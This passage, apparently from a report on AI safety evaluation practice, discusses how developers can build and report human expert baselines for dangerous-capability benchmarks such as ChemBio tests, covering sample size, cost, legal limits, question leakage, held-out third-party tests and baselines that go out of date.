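| Review | How long the safety team had to study the results | A few days before release |

McCaslin and colleagues warn against comparing a model only with other models, rather than with a fixed human baseline. If each new model is a little more capable than the last, every comparison can look reassuring while the absolute level of danger keeps rising.

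Developers could report much of this without new research. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM and concluded that developers could improve considerably by copying each other's best practices. The reports were weakest at giving example questions and describing how testers had tried to get the best performance from the model.

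### Scarce experts, leaked items and fast-changing models

Researchers often say that they cannot find enough experts. Dividing the same number of readings among more experts, so that each does fewer, can make the baseline much more precise. In the earlier table, 500 readings gave a margin of error about half as wide when 25 radiologists each read a different 20 X-rays as when five all read the same 100. If only five were available, giving each a different 100 X-rays would still narrow the margin from 9.7 points to about 8.1. The researchers would then need reference answers for 500 X-rays instead of 100, and should give some X-rays to more than one radiologist to see how often they disagree.

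Cost is a weaker excuse for a large developer. In an invented example of good reporting, McCaslin and colleagues describe 15 experts, each paid $200 an hour for up to eight hours. That comes to at most $24,000 before bonuses, which is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. But the resulting baseline is imprecise. The experts average 62%, with a confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%, so a developer whose model scored 70% could not safely claim that it beats experts of that kind.

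Sometimes the law can prevent developers from running a human baseline, for example when export controls restrict who may see the questions. STREAM then lets developers explain the problem and use another reference point, such as scores that a panel of specialists agreed in advance would worry them. This is a reasonable substitute for a human baseline when making a safety decision, but it does not support a claim that the model outperforms people.

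The worry about leaks is more serious, because a model trained on a test's questions can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. But researchers can report results for each question without publishing its text, in a table that lists the question's code, type and difficulty level.

Another solution is to have an outside body hold the test. NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that evaluates models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Because outsiders cannot look for wrong answers in a secret key, an independent reviewer should check the items, and the holder can publish old ones when it replaces them. For dangerous subjects, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the sensitive details to a third party, such as a government institute, and printing its statement in the report.

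A human baseline does not depend on any particular model, so researchers can test people on a set of items once and run every later model on the same set. Because models change faster than researchers can recruit experts, the best time to collect the baseline is before the model exists. The EU Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, which would leave little time to find, brief and test a group of specialists.

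If a developer later drops some questions, such as those that need images, it can use the human results for each question to recalculate the human score on the rest.

Human baselines also become outdated as questions leak, professional knowledge changes, and people start to use AI in their ordinary work. "Experts with their usual tools" may soon mean experts with a language model. Researchers can check for such changes by testing a few new people on part of the set each year. A small shift matters only when the scores are close, since a five-point error in the human baseline could erase an AI lead of two points but not one of 40.
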